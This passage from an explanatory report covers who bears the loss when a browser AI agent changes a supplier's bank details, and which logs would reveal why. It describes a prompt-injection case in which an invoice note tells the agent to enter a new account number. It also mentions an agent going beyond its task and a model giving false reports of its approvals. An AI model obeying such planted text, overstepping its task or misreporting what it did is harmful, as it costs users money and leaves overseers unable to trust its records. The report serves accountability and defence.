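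These rules assume a human helper. A bank could argue that the customer made the payment herself using a tool, or that she gave the agent's developer access to her account. Either way, she would bear the loss if the agent made an ordinary mistake. If an attacker redirected the agent, she can respond that the attacker started the transfer and that she never gave him access. Her case is then similar to one involving a stolen password, but she has to show that an attack took place.

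Regulation E doesn't cover the office manager's business account. Most business transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which gives the company less protection. If the company and its bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, a payment usually counts as the company's own even if nobody there authorized it. The company can sometimes shift the loss by proving that the culprit was neither someone it trusted with payments nor someone who got in through its own systems. An agent in the office manager's session makes this very difficult to prove.

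European customers start from a better position, because their bank must normally refund a payment they didn't consent to. But a customer bears the whole loss if her own gross negligence caused it. Banks and customers could easily disagree about whether giving an agent access to the account was grossly negligent.

### An employee who lets the agent in

The accounting company's contract is with the office manager's employer. If she uses an agent that the terms forbid, the employer may be in breach without anyone else there knowing. Outsiders can generally hold an employer to what its staff do within their jobs. Since the employer gave her the power to match payments and change bank details, it would struggle to argue that it isn't bound by what she or her agent does in the account.

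Between her and her employer, the answer depends on her contract and any policy about AI. Under *Van Buren*, she is unlikely to violate the US federal hacking law if she is entitled to open the account but uses it in a way her employer prohibits. Her employer could still discipline her, especially if she sent suppliers' details to a developer it has no agreement with.

A personal subscription makes matters worse, because the employer can't apply its own settings to it and the record of what the agent did stays in the employee's account when she leaves. An employer that manages its staff's browsers can stop them from installing the extension. If it wants them to use agents, it would do better to provide an account and say which dashboards they may use the agent on.

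### What the logs would have to show

Suppose somebody discovers in December that Acme's bank details changed on 18 November at 14:32. The accounting service's log shows the office manager's name, because the request carried her session cookie. If the agent worked through an extension, the network address and browser are hers as well. A cloud browser might leave a data centre's address. A signed request would identify the agent's developer if the service kept the signature, but none of these records would show why the change happened.

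To find out, someone would need several records from two companies.

| Record | Who has it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The old and new values, the account and the time | The accounting service | What changed |
| A signature, or a separate account for the agent | The accounting service | Whether the agent made the change |
| The user's messages and the exact details of each approval | The developer | What she asked for and agreed to |
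| Everything the agent read before the change | The developer | Where the new account number came from |
| Each action, with the control it hit | The developer | Whether the agent did what it was trying to do |

An instruction would appear in the office manager's messages, or in an approval that displayed the new account number. In an attack, the number would come from an outsider's text that also told the agent to use it. A mistake might appear as a click meant for the next row, or as a number the agent copied from the wrong supplier.

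Copilot Studio records much of this. According to Microsoft, its logs include the type, coordinates and time of every action, the credentials involved and the number of times the agent turned to a person. Companies can export the logs or send them to Purview, Microsoft's compliance product.

Replaying the screenshots can expose a mistake, but an attack may be harder to see because screenshots don't show hidden text. If the agent reads the page's code, the log has to keep that code too, which adds to the personal data the company stores. The harness should write the log because a model's own reports are unreliable, as the false ones in Hossen's approval experiment showed.

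Someone also has to match entries in the two companies' records. A click at 14:32:05 in the developer's log probably caused the change at 14:32:07 in the service's log, but the same request number in both would confirm it. The office manager may have trouble getting either record in enough detail to convince her bank, and the developer may have deleted its copy by the time she asks.

A complete log can still leave the cause uncertain. Suppose the notes on invoice 1041 say "Please update our bank details" and give a new number, which the agent enters. If Acme really has changed banks, the agent went beyond its task but entered the right number. If a fraudster sent the invoice, the note was an attack. The log would be the same in both cases, so someone would have to telephone Acme to find out.
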